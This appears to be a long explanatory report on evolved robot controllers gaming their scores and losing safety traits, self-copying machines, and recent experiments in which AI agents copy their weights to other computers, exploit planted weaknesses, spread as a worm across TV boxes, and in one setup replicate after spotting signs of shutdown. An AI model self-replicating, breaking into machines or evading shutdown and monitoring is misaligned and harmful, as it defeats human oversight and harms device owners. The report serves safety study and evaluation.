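The same collection has many cases where a controller or body earned a high score without doing what the researchers wanted. Lehman and colleagues think this is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users. Three of the cases involve simulated bodies that evolved together with their controllers.

- In 1994 Karl Sims wanted block-built creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Instead of limbs that pushed them along, they evolved tall, stiff bodies that fell over, and some added a somersault to get further. Sims had to let each creature settle before the scoring began.
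- Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, and first scored the greatest height of the centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far the block that had started lowest got from the ground, and the new scores were almost ten times higher. The creatures were heavy blocks on top of a long pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air.
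- Nick Cheney and colleagues bred soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using coarser time steps for smaller bodies. The robots shrank to a few cells. At that coarseness their lowest cells could sink into the floor between two steps, the simulator pushed them out again, and the robots vibrated quickly across the ground.

Krcah's case is the most worrying of the three for anyone who hopes to fix scores as problems appear, because he closed one loophole and the new score had another. The scores alone looked very good, and he discovered the problem only by watching the creatures. Watching was enough in all three cases, because a falling tower is easy to tell from a walking animal. The cases show that a high score is poor evidence that a controller does what its makers meant, but they don't show how often a breeding program goes wrong, because they were selected from 90 submissions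 to a call for surprising anecdotes.

### Why testing misses such behaviour

Testing controllers before installation helps a good deal, but a test measures only what someone thought to measure. In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, Lehman (2019) gives the example of a robot that reaches its destination but knocks over an expensive vase on the way. The score may describe the goal perfectly and still leave out the vase, along with everything else people would take for granted. Lehman points out that most simulated arenas contain only walls and the objects the task needs. Because there is no vase to break in such an arena, a perfect record there doesn't show how the robot would behave in an office.

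Engineers can't easily read an evolved controller as they would an ordinary program, because nobody chose its weights for a reason and the weights have no labels. The networks in the altruism experiment had only 33 weights. When Waibel and colleagues made single, moderate mutations in 4,000 robots under each of two conditions, more than 40 per cent of the mutations changed a robot's performance by over a quarter. In about 59 per cent of cases, the effect of a mutation depended on which variant the robot had of some other gene. Because the effect of one weight often depends on others, engineers learn little by inspecting them one at a time. Researchers can still study a network as a whole, as those who studied the robots with batteries did, but that takes far more work than breeding it.

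Evolving robots can also lose abilities that selection does not maintain. One population of predators became so good at catching prey that it lost the ability to avoid walls. A predator nearly always caught its prey before it would have hit a wall, so mutations that damaged wall avoidance barely reduced its fitness. Watching the hunts would not have revealed this loss, but in an empty arena the same robots would have driven into the wall, unlike their ancestors.

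Waibel and colleagues measured this kind of drift. When r equalled c/b, sharing food neither helped nor hurt a robot's genotype, and the average level of sharing stayed near its starting point of 50 per cent. But populations drifted far above and below that average, and the variance between them was more than ten times as high as when selection favoured or opposed sharing. If a trait matters to people but doesn't affect the score, such as keeping clear of children, the breeding program will do nothing to preserve it.

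Weak selection also leaves robots in the same population different from each other, so samples can be misleading. An inspector who tested five robots picked at random from the last generations of Mitri and colleagues' experiment would have had about a 55 per cent chance of finding none that lit up near the food more than half the time. Engineers usually install exact copies of one tested controller, which removes this problem unless the robots keep evolving after delivery.

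### Embodied evolution

In *embodied evolution*, robots exchange and select controllers while they work, with no central program managing the population or deciding which robots reproduce. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) describes the loop that each robot runs. The robot drives around under its current controller and, if it has a task, keeps its own score. When two robots meet, they swap genotypes and store the ones they receive. After a set time, or when its energy runs out, a robot picks one or more stored genotypes, recombines or mutates them, and switches to the resulting controller.

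In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) describe building the first such system, with eight small robots powered by an electrified floor. The researchers wanted to avoid unrealistic simulators and the long wait when one robot tests every controller in turn. The evolved controllers did better than one the researchers had designed by hand.

Lehman and colleagues describe light-seeking robots built by Watson and Ficici. The textbook design drives each wheel from the light sensor on the opposite side, so the robot steers towards the lamp in a wavering line. Some of the evolved robots backed into the light instead, and others reached it by spinning in loops. Spinning still worked at high speed and when the robots' hardware differed, and the robots got stuck in corners less often, although the movement looked inefficient.

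Embodied evolution avoids the reality gap because controllers evolve where the robots work, but it also changes what selection rewards. In an ordinary breeding program, a controller reproduces only if it scores well. In embodied evolution it must also reach other robots, so a controller can spread simply because it brings its robot near more of the others. Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014), in *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, separated the two effects with 100 simulated robots. Each robot drove around broadcasting its genotype over a distance of about nine body lengths, then stopped and collected genotypes from robots that passed by. In one version, it chose among these genotypes according to how many pucks the robots that had carried them had picked up. In another, it chose at random, with no measure of success.

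Without a task score, selection continued, but only for spreading. Controllers that kept their robots moving reached more of the stopped robots and became more common. Successful transmissions levelled off at around 40 per 1,000 time steps with or without a task. The robots collected far more pucks when pucks counted towards a score, so a task score can steer such a population.

These controllers are closer to the replicators discussed earlier than controllers bred by an outside program are, but they still can't multiply freely. The number of robots is fixed, each robot runs one controller at a time, and engineers wrote the code that does the copying. Bredeche and colleagues found that the tasks so far had been simple, such as navigation, surveillance and collecting objects. They saw a risk that robots would adapt in directions their users don't want, and thought close supervision might be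 impossible in the situations where self-adapting robots would be most useful.

### Is any of this special to evolution?

Most engineers who train robots today use *reinforcement learning* rather than evolution. A robot, usually simulated, tries actions, and an algorithm adjusts its network to earn more reward. These controllers also surprise their makers. A badly chosen reward can lead to the same tricks as a badly chosen fitness score, the trained networks are just as hard to interpret, and training can neglect whatever the reward leaves out. Someone might therefore reasonably object that evolution adds nothing to the danger.

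This objection seems right for breeding in a laboratory. Lehman takes five safety problems that other researchers had listed for machine learning in general and finds that all of them also arise in evolution. The vase was originally an example about reinforcement learning, as was a cleaning robot that earns a reward for each mess it clears up and therefore makes more messes.

The objection is weaker for embodied evolution. Haasdijk and colleagues' controllers spread by getting into other robots, even though there was no reward to exploit. Relatedness can also affect robots that learn from each other, though not a robot that learns alone. According to *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, robots that learn socially can come to give up some of their own chances of survival to help those with whom they share information.

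As of 2026, most robots in use do neither kind of adapting. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) surveys how developers train human-shaped robots. The robots learn to walk and coordinate their bodies through reinforcement learning. *World models*, which are learned simulators, predict the results of a robot's possible actions. *Vision-language-action models* turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. Developers typically train all of these before delivery and then freeze them, although the robot's joints wear out and its surroundings change.

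The survey covers attempts to let robots keep changing after delivery. Its model of a robot has five parts that could change: the controller, the perception system, the memory, the way it plans tasks, and the software's representation of the robot's body. These parts stay constant while the robot acts from moment to moment, but a slower process updates them over hours or months, using the robot's experience. Nguyen and colleagues call this self-evolution only if the change responds to the robot's experience, lasts, and is at least partly initiated by the robot. For example, a robot might practise a skill it keeps getting wrong or invent new tasks to learn from.

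Despite the name, this is learning by a single robot, not Darwinian evolution. It could become something close to evolution if a company compared the updates of thousands of robots, copied the best updates to the other robots and let them all diverge again. The company would then be running an evolutionary algorithm, which it could stop by no longer sending out updates. That would be much easier than recalling robots that swap controllers whenever they meet.

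Even without selection, updates can undo what earlier tests established, so Nguyen and colleagues propose that each update should pass a check before it takes effect, with people overseeing the process. They are encouraged that developers increasingly put changes into small, removable add-on modules and leave the main network alone. But they also find that world models are gradually replacing people in doing the checks. A world model is still a simulator, and good results in a simulator can be misleading, as they were with Cheney's vibrating robots.

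According to the survey, existing safeguards don't explicitly prevent an update from erasing a skill that safety depends on, as happened when the predators lost their ability to avoid walls. They also largely ignore changes to the robot's body. There is no standard benchmark for robots of this kind. Nguyen and colleagues want one that follows a robot over time and measures, among other things, how often its updates make it less safe.

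## Can robots build copies of themselves and pass on variations?

The robots that ran these evolved controllers came from workshops and factories. Robots would have to build other robots for their numbers to grow without anyone ordering more. For their bodies to evolve as well, each new robot would have to inherit a design that sometimes varies. Engineers have mostly worked on these problems separately. Some have built machines that assemble copies of themselves from supplied parts, and others have built robots from inherited descriptions.

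### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a team at the University of Santa Clara in California spent ten weeks planning a factory on the Moon that could build more factories. According to NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the factory would start from a 100-ton "seed" sent from Earth. Using only lunar materials and established processing methods, the seed would expand until it could make useful products and copies of itself, which could replicate in turn.

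Freitas and Zachary (1981) described a lunar factory that would grow outwards from a seed. Five paving robots would melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to lay a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and haul the soil inside. There, one department would extract chemical elements, another would turn them into parts and electronics, and a third would assemble the parts into machines.

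Freitas and Zachary reported that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc was about to open a plant where robots would make other robots, with only about 100 people supervising. But such a plant is far from self-replicating, because its robots don't mine the metal or build the next plant.

Engineers on Earth could redesign each new lunar factory by remote control, so the factories would not have to be identical. People would choose the variations, as in ordinary engineering. But *More Recent Developments* recounts that the team suspected a machine able to reproduce in an unstructured place would also need some ability to reprogram itself. NASA did not pursue the project, so nobody knows whether such a factory could copy itself or how long it would take.

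### Robots that copied themselves

The NASA team's example of trivial replication was a robot that only has to put a fuse into a second, otherwise finished robot. The self-copying robots that engineers have built are much closer to this than to the lunar factory.

Suthakorn and colleagues built an early self-replicating robot from Lego. *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications* describes how it followed lines on the ground, found four preassembled subsystems and joined them into a working replica without human help. The replica's controller already contained the same program as the original's.

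In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University used smaller and more uniform parts. *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), the university's account, describes their *Molecubes* as cubes about four inches on a side, with electromagnets on their faces. Each cube has two halves that swivel against each other, so a stack can bend. To copy itself, a stack of four cubes bent over, set its top cube on the table, and added more cubes that it fetched from "feeding stations". A stack cannot reach over another of the same height, so the half-built copy helped by standing itself up.

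The robot took two and a half minutes to copy itself, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*. It drew power from the table and used cubes supplied by the researchers. It did nothing useful apart from copying itself. Lipson and a colleague pointed out that rabbits also depend on their surroundings, replicating well in a forest, poorly in a desert and worse still in deep space.

The longest run of generations came from living material. *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with clusters of frog cells, usually called *xenobots*. The researchers left stem cells from frog embryos in salt water, where about 3,000 cells would stick together in a ball. After three days the ball grew tiny beating hairs and could swim. The researchers put 12 balls in a dish six centimetres across, with about 60,000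 loose cells. The swimming balls pushed loose cells into piles, and piles of at least 50 cells developed over five days into new swimming balls. No new balls formed without the original 12.

Each round took a week, after which the researchers moved the offspring to a new dish with more loose cells. In four of five trials the balls reproduced for one generation, and in the fifth for two. The offspring became fewer and smaller until they could no longer swim. The researchers then ran an evolutionary algorithm in a simulator to find a better shape for the founders, and it produced a C. They sculpted real clusters into that shape by hand, and these lasted up to four generations. Their offspring were ordinary balls, however, so selection could not build on the better shape.

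Lipson's later group at Columbia University went back to machines and built robots that grow by absorbing parts, described in *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2025. The basic part is a bar with magnets at both ends that can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. A single bar can only crawl backwards and forwards. In the main experiment, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then joined up. This flat shape crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a slope.

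A seven-bar robot could also help make another robot. Standing on a raised platform, it lowered its stick through a gap, caught a star and a triangle that had joined below, and lifted them until they closed into a tetrahedron. The new robot crawled away about ten minutes after the start. This worked in three of ten attempts, after dozens of trials to adjust the set-up. The new robot had no stick, so it would have had to find a seventh bar to become a copy of its helper.

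People supplied the bars and their charged batteries, and an operator controlled the bars from a keyboard throughout. Wyder and colleagues also simulated random movements. In 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each, the bars often formed the flat shape but never a tetrahedron. The researchers inferred that the bars would have formed one with more time, and could therefore "grow" by chance alone. That may be true, but robots that relied on chance would not multiply quickly.

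*Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), from the same laboratory, came closer to real copying. Each module has two triangular segments connected by two motorised joints. Five modules make a body the researchers call a seal, and three make a trilobite. An operator steered a seal towards five loose modules in turn, and each attached magnetically. The new modules folded into a second seal while still attached, and a programmed movement then pulled the two apart. The parent kept all five of its original modules, as a plant does when it buds. The researchers report one success with each body shape. They have not yet tested whether an offspring can make a robot of its own.

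### Why the copies do not evolve

In all these cases, the parts already contain the instructions. Each new Molecube comes with the complete replication program, supplied by the researchers, so the copy would not inherit a change in the parent's program. The Lego robot's replica was also programmed in advance, and the loose frog cells already had a frog's DNA. In von Neumann's scheme, by contrast, the parent copies its own tape. Eiben and colleagues likewise do not count Molecubes as evolvable, because the robots had no genetic encoding and the replica was identical.

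Inheritance might not be very hard to add. The modules in the budding experiment already receive commands by radio, so a parent could probably transmit its own program, with occasional errors, to each blank module it picked up. The program could also specify the body, since the same module can form either a seal or a trilobite. Robots that collected modules faster would then leave more copies. *More Recent Developments* says that some earlier machines of this type could also, in theory, pass on mutations, but that they reproduce so slowly, and need such specialised surroundings, that significant evolution would require much more research.

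The supply of modules would be harder to replace. Each one contains two motors, a battery and a small computer, and the robots can attach modules but not make them.

### Closure in numbers

The NASA team paid much attention to closure, the share of itself that a machine can produce without outside supply. *More Recent Developments* explains that in 1967 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse had focused instead on everything a replicator needs from its surroundings, which can include energy, tools, information and ready-made parts. He called this the *Rahmen*, or frame. A replicator is less autonomous when its frame is more complicated.

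Even a machine with high closure can depend completely on its suppliers. Suppose that a machine of mass m makes a share c of that mass itself, and people supply the rest. Then

imports = (1 − c) × m × number of new machines.

A one-tonne machine that makes 95 per cent of its own mass needs 50 kilograms of imports for each copy. If a population starts with one such machine and doubles ten times, it reaches 1,024 machines, and the 1,023 copies use about 51 tonnes of imports. The tenth doubling takes 512 times as much as the first, so the supply has to grow as fast as the population. If people instead deliver a constant one tonne a year, the population can gain only 20 machines a year, whatever its size.

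Closure also limits how much money replication can save. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, assumed that landing one kilogram on the Moon costs $2 million. Sending a one-tonne seed factory would therefore cost $2 billion. If it made a thousand copies of itself, the cost would fall to $2,000 per kilogram of factory, and with a million copies it would fall to $2. These figures assume the copies need nothing from Earth. If a fraction of each copy's mass had to be imported at the same price, the cost per kilogram could never fall below that fraction of $2 million.

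| Closure by mass | Imports for each one-tonne copy | Copies a year if imports stay at one tonne a year | Lowest possible cost per kilogram on the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 kg | 10 | $200,000 |
| 95% | 50 kg | 20 | $100,000 |
| 99% | 10 kg | 100 | $20,000 |
| 100% | None | Imports set no limit | Close to zero |

With a constant supply of outside parts, raising closure (the share of itself a machine can make) from 95 to 99 per cent allows five times as many copies a year, but the total still grows linearly. Exponential growth on that supply requires full closure, and even then energy and raw materials would eventually run short.

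Mass is also a poor measure of how much a machine depends on outside parts. A chip may weigh only a few grams, but a robot that can make 99.9 per cent of its own mass and not the chip cannot build a working copy of itself unless someone supplies one.

### Chips, motors and batteries

The RepRap is an open-source 3D printer designed to print parts for more RepRaps. Ellery noted that it could print only its own plastic parts, not its metal rods, motors, electronics or sensors. It also could not assemble the parts, fetch its own raw material or generate its own power.

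Chips are the hardest of these to make. A chip factory costs billions, uses around 30 different physical and chemical processes, and needs a large stock of chemicals. A replicator that made its own chips would have to include such a factory and make every tool in it, every tool that made those tools, and so on. Ellery considered this totally infeasible.

Motors are simpler, but they combine several materials in a tight arrangement. An ordinary electric motor has a core of thin steel layers separated by insulation, with wire wound around it, and the motor has to turn without much friction. Metal, plastic and ceramics each need different printing conditions, so a single printer could not easily make a motor in one piece. Batteries are similarly difficult, since a typical rechargeable battery needs thin layers of purified chemicals inside a sealed case.

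Ellery nevertheless thinks that a replicator could make everything it needs, provided engineers design it to use very few materials, types of parts and processes. He starts with the motor, because lathes, pumps, drills, wheels and robot arms are all mainly arrangements of motors. He argues that if a 3D printer could make a complete motor, including its sensors and control circuit, it could make almost any machine.

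He would replace chips with vacuum tubes, the glass valves used in early computers, which are much simpler to manufacture. Colossus, the wartime code-breaking computer at Bletchley Park, ran on 2,400 of them, and one tube in a BBC transmitter worked for 232,592 hours, or more than 26 years. He would also replace batteries with heavy flywheels, which store energy when motors spin them up.

By 2016 he had achieved only part of this. The printed plastic parts in his first motor rubbed against each other too much. A metal version turned, but only about once a second. He then began to print the steel layers for a conventional motor. He had not yet printed a working circuit, but his group had built a controller from two electronic neurons that steered a small robot around obstacles.

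Ellery concluded that nothing fundamental prevents robots from building copies of themselves. Developing such robots could still take many decades of engineering.

His design rules out modern computers and efficient solar cells, so a robot that made all its own parts would probably have a much cruder controller than one built with purchased chips. This somewhat reduces the worry about highly intelligent replicators, but it is less reassuring about robots that multiply like locusts, since the robots that evolved deceptive signals had networks with only 30 connections.

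A system could reach full closure in stages. *More Recent Developments* describes a 2013 proposal by Philip Metzger and colleagues for a lunar industry that people would at first operate from Earth. It would start out unable to replicate fully but make more of its own equipment over time. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) proposes launching a 10-tonne unit that would grow to 100 tonnes before copying itself. Ellery would deliberately stop just short of full closure. His process needs sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon, so people on Earth could limit replication by withholding salt.

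### Robots built from inherited descriptions

Other researchers started from inheritance and left the copying to outside equipment. Eiben and colleagues divide robot reproduction into two steps. First, a computer produces a new genotype, which existing breeding programs do easily. The second step, building the body that the genotype describes, is the hard one.

The Golem project (2000), by Lipson and Jordan Pollack, built physical robots only after evolution had finished in simulation, so none of them had offspring. A program bred simulated bodies made of bars and motors, together with the neural networks that controlled them, and scored each by how far it travelled. A 3D printer then produced the best designs. According to *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications*, the finished robots moved much as their simulated versions had. The breeding and printing were automatic, but *More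 Recent Developments* lists Golem among projects with a "human in the loop".

Bodies bred in simulation do not always perform as well when built. Wyder and colleagues measured how many body lengths their robots crawled in one cycle of movement. In the simulator, a single bar, a triangle and a tetrahedron were nearly equal, at 0.36, 0.34 and 0.33. On a real carpeted slope, the tetrahedron crawled 0.27 and the single bar 0.21, but the triangle only 0.06, partly because it kept sliding back. A breeding program that relied on the simulated scores could easily have kept the triangle and discarded the tetrahedron.

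Researchers can avoid this problem by building and testing every generation. Luzius Brodbeck, Simon Hauser and Fumiya Iida did so in their Cambridge experiments of 2015. Their equipment assembled modular robots from their genotypes, a process Eiben and colleagues describe as semi-automated, and the researchers tested the robots in hardware. But the robots were built and tested one at a time, so no more than one existed physically at once, and the rest of the population existed only as records.

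In the Robot Baby Project (2016), robots shared an environment, and their offspring joined them there after its "birth". This is closer to what people usually mean by reproduction. But the robots in this project, like those in the Golem and Cambridge projects, had no sensors, so none of them could have looked for a mate or spare parts.

The Autonomous Robot Evolution project added sensors and, from 2019, a fabricator in Bristol. It is the only one of these four projects whose construction Eiben and colleagues call hands-free, though Eiben helped to develop the fabricator. In a system of this kind, robot arms collect the 3D-printed body parts, fetch ready-made components from a store that people must keep stocked, and assemble the robot. The system then installs the controller and switches the robot on.

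People also have to build the fabricator, which cannot make another fabricator. Like bred controllers, the robots it makes therefore evolve but do not copy themselves. Eiben and colleagues would deliberately keep this limit by confining all reproduction to a central facility.

Evolving bodies would also be slow. In the maze experiment, a population of 80 needed just under 100 generations to drive well, which meant up to 8,000 tests. Each new controller was just a program loaded into the same robot, but testing 8,000 new bodies would require building 8,000 robots. At an hour per robot, one fabricator would need about 11 months to evolve a single population.

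### The forecast for 2031

In 2021, Eiben and colleagues predicted that robots able to reproduce and evolve at least semi-autonomously would probably arrive within a decade, which leaves about five years. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what counts as semi-autonomous. If the term allows a fabricator to build the robots and people to keep it stocked, most of the necessary technology already existed in 2021. Someone would still have to run it as one system for several generations without otherwise intervening, which seems quite achievable by 2031.

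The Columbia experiments of 2025 and 2026 are the more relevant test if the robots themselves have to build their offspring, but an operator steered the robots in both, and neither involved inherited variation. Zhang and colleagues plan to replace the operator with sensors and automatic control, repeat the copying many more times, and test whether an offspring can reproduce. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* predicted a similar order for replicating factories, with control signals coming from outside at first and increasingly from within later.

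The operator may well be the easiest thing to remove, because steering a slow robot towards a magnet is a control problem that progress in AI should help with. But a better controller does not enable the robot to make motors and chips. If robots also had to make those, the forecast for 2031 would look far too optimistic.

Older predictions offer little guidance. In 1991 Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin expected artificial life forms that reproduce and evolve to appear within 50 to 100 years, or between 2041 and 2091. Freitas and Zachary wanted their lunar factory to rely on technology that a dedicated effort could plausibly develop in two decades. Those two decades ended in 2001 without a factory, but NASA never funded the effort, so this is weak evidence against the estimate.

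A robot that assembles another from supplied modules and gives it a slightly altered copy of its own program could plausibly appear in a laboratory before 2031. Such robots would be physical machines that both copy themselves and evolve, but their population could grow only as long as people kept supplying modules.

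## How close is software to copying itself without human help?

To copy itself, a program needs only another computer, and factories have already made billions of them, whereas a robot needs a supply of motors, batteries and chips to build another robot. In von Neumann's terms, a program is almost all tape (the stored instructions), and the computer it runs on acts as the constructor and the copier. Low closure therefore hardly limits a program's spread, which depends mainly on how many suitable computers it can reach.

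An ordinary computer worm can run on nearly any machine of the right type because it is small and needs little memory. Finding a machine that can run an AI system is much harder.

### What an AI system has to copy

Recent tests of self-copying AI have used *large language models*, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. Like the evolved robot controllers, they consist of weights, but they have billions, compared with 30 in the signalling robots. A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a second program, called a *harness* or *scaffold*, which runs the commands in that text and feeds back the results. The model and harness together are called an *agent*, and a working copy must include both.

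The weights take up much more space than the harness. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, or about 14 gigabytes if each weight is rounded to four bits. The new computer also has to hold the weights in memory while it runs the model (*inference*). Few household devices have enough memory for that.

The copy then has to keep running. Somebody must pay for a rented computer, and the owner of a hijacked one may notice something wrong and switch it off.

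An ordinary worm follows fixed instructions and tends to fail on machines its author didn't plan for. But an AI worm could work out for itself how to run on an unfamiliar device, as Zhou and Freeman (2026) point out in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. Both work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Some agents can't access their own weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, and users reach the models over the internet. An agent built on such a model could copy its harness, but the copy would stop working if the company switched off the server. Most tests therefore use *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. In *personality self-replication*, an agent would copy the instructions and memories that give it its character, but not its weights, so the files would be far smaller.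 *Personality Self-Replicators* treats this as a separate threat, partly because copying weights is hard for current models.

### Copying onto a computer that people provide

In the simplest test, researchers give an agent a second computer and tell it to copy itself there. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) ran this test at Fudan University in Shanghai on 32 models with up to 123 billion weights, and reported the results in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They put each model in the same harness and told it to replicate, but not how.

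The target was a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with only basic software installed. The agent had to log in, transfer its code and weights, install any missing software, and start the model and then the harness. An attempt succeeded only if the copy was running, answered messages, and could continue without the original.

Each of the 32 agents had ten attempts to copy itself, and 11 succeeded at least once. Success rates rose with model size, from 10 per cent at 14 billion weights to 70 per cent at 123 billion. The same group's *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) had already reported success in 50 per cent of trials for a model from Meta and 90 per cent for one from Alibaba.

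Ten attempts per model are too few to estimate success rates precisely. A model that succeeded once could have a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, and one that failed all ten times might still succeed in a quarter of a longer series. The study therefore shows that several ordinary models of early 2025 could copy themselves, and it leaves open whether the other 21 could too.

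Pan and colleagues also tried three harder situations. In one, the target computer had missing software, little disk space and a restricted network. In another, they told the agent to avoid being shut down. In the third, an agent working on an unrelated task came across signs that people meant to shut it down, and nobody had told it to copy itself. Some attempts succeeded in each situation. The third matters most for loss of control, because no person decided to make the copy. But a few successes under conditions designed to prompt them are weak evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

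In the same year, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute reached a more reassuring conclusion in *RepliBench*. They tested five leading models and found that none posed a credible threat of self-replication. Their standard was stricter than that of Pan and colleagues. Besides copying itself onto a computer, an agent would have to obtain money and computing power, get its weights out of their owner's systems, and keep the copy running for a long time.

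Black and colleagues divided these abilities into 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the families, and in nine of them on the hardest versions of the tasks. This is a fairly lenient standard. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in ten = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

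which passes one half once p reaches about 7 per cent. An agent that had to get through four such tasks in a row, with one attempt at each, would succeed about once in 40,000 tries. At 90 per cent per task it would succeed about two times in three. Models can therefore look hopeless at the whole process while they improve at the parts, and then become capable of it quite suddenly.

The models could already rent cloud computers, write programs that spread by themselves, and extract weights protected by simple security. They struggled with companies' identity checks on new customers, and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably. Pan and colleagues' agents faced no identity checks, because the researchers supplied the computer. An agent that breaks into computers would not face them either.

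### Breaking into the next computer

In 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether software could copy itself without human help. The AI agents had to find a weakness in another computer on an isolated network, break in, and start a working copy of a model and harness there. Success rates varied widely.

| Model that ran the attempt | Weights it copied | Success rate |
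|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | About 5% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | Its own | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | Its own | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |

Alibaba's Qwen models have open weights. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen because they could not reach their own weights. Opus 4.6 was therefore installing another model rather than replicating itself, and any line of agents it started would consist of Qwen agents, which were much worse at the task.

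The Qwen results matter more for self-replication, despite their lower percentages, because a successful copy could attack another computer and make a further copy. The 27-billion-weight model also beat an older model more than four times its size, so the advantage of size that Pan and colleagues found doesn't hold across generations of models. The smaller model needed only one A100, an Nvidia chip made for data centres.

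The researchers helped by planting the weaknesses and telling the agents to replicate. The Decoder notes that the experiment tested whether models can copy themselves, not whether they tend to.

Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, said that the world was "rapidly approaching" a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Landymore reports in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who did not take part, was less worried. O'Reilly compared the test computers to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. He did think this was probably the first time an AI model had exploited weaknesses to copy itself onto a new server. But malware has copied itself for decades, and he knew of no case outside a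 laboratory where malware containing a language model had done so.

O'Reilly is right that exploiting planted weaknesses doesn't show that a model could succeed against a well-defended company. But such an easy test doesn't rule it out, and models are improving quickly, as the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 suggests.

His other objection was that an agent that sent 100 gigabytes across a company's network each time it broke into a computer would be very conspicuous. That seems a strong argument where somebody is watching the network. It is weaker for smaller models, and weaker still in homes, where hardly anyone checks what a television is sending.

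The experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking than about an AI getting out of control on its own. These risks overlap because a criminal might deliberately release a self-copying agent and then be unable to stop it.

### Running on cheap devices

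Large models need data-centre chips, which are expensive and have owners who look after them. On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported experiments on whether small models could instead spread through household electronics, such as smart ovens and the cheap boxes that connect televisions to the internet.

The researchers first tested whether a small model could set up inference on unfamiliar hardware, and one with 9 billion weights succeeded on eight of the nine types of device they tried. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that when models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. Such notes are a simple form of inheritance, which bears on whether self-copying programs could evolve.

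Another experiment tested whether cheap hardware could run a more capable model. Zhou and Freeman bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little for Google's Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights, so they split one copy across all 15 boxes, which together cost roughly $825. The model ran at only 0.39 tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) per second, so a plan of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes to write.

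Even millions of such devices would provide little computing power. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, once infected more than two million, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the researchers' estimate that a network of that size would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, or one chip for every 50,000 devices.

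The last experiment tested the whole copying cycle. The researchers set up eight cloud computers behind a firewall to behave like Android devices, and put an AI worm on one of them. It had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model that completed the cycle, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence.

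This doesn't contradict Palisade's results, in which a model with 27 billion weights broke in and copied itself a third of the time, because the tasks were different. Palisade's copies went onto computers that could run them, whereas Zhou and Freeman's worm had to work with several small Android devices. A model may be able to copy itself from one server to another well before it can spread through televisions.

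GLM-5.2 is larger than the models that might fit on household devices. Zhou and Freeman estimated how fast small models had been improving and concluded that, at the same rate, one would match GLM-5.2 in this test by the end of 2026. Small replicators that carry their own weights might be possible soon afterwards. Zhou and Freeman expected these replicators to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling every few days.

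### Did the experiments show self-replication?

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux project and runs the software company CIQ, argued that the experiments involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The researchers' own testing software launched the programs, and the researchers explicitly told the programs to spread. The worm didn't have to break into anything, since the target machines had an open connection that required no login. Kurtzer wrote that the researchers had set up the test so that it would succeed, and that "even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline". The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo, a journalist at The Register, made similar objections.

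Zhou and Freeman had already acknowledged some of these limits in their post. They described the result as an upper bound on real-world success because of the missing login, and called their forecast for small models a rough estimate. They also disclosed that the model directing the worm ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it.

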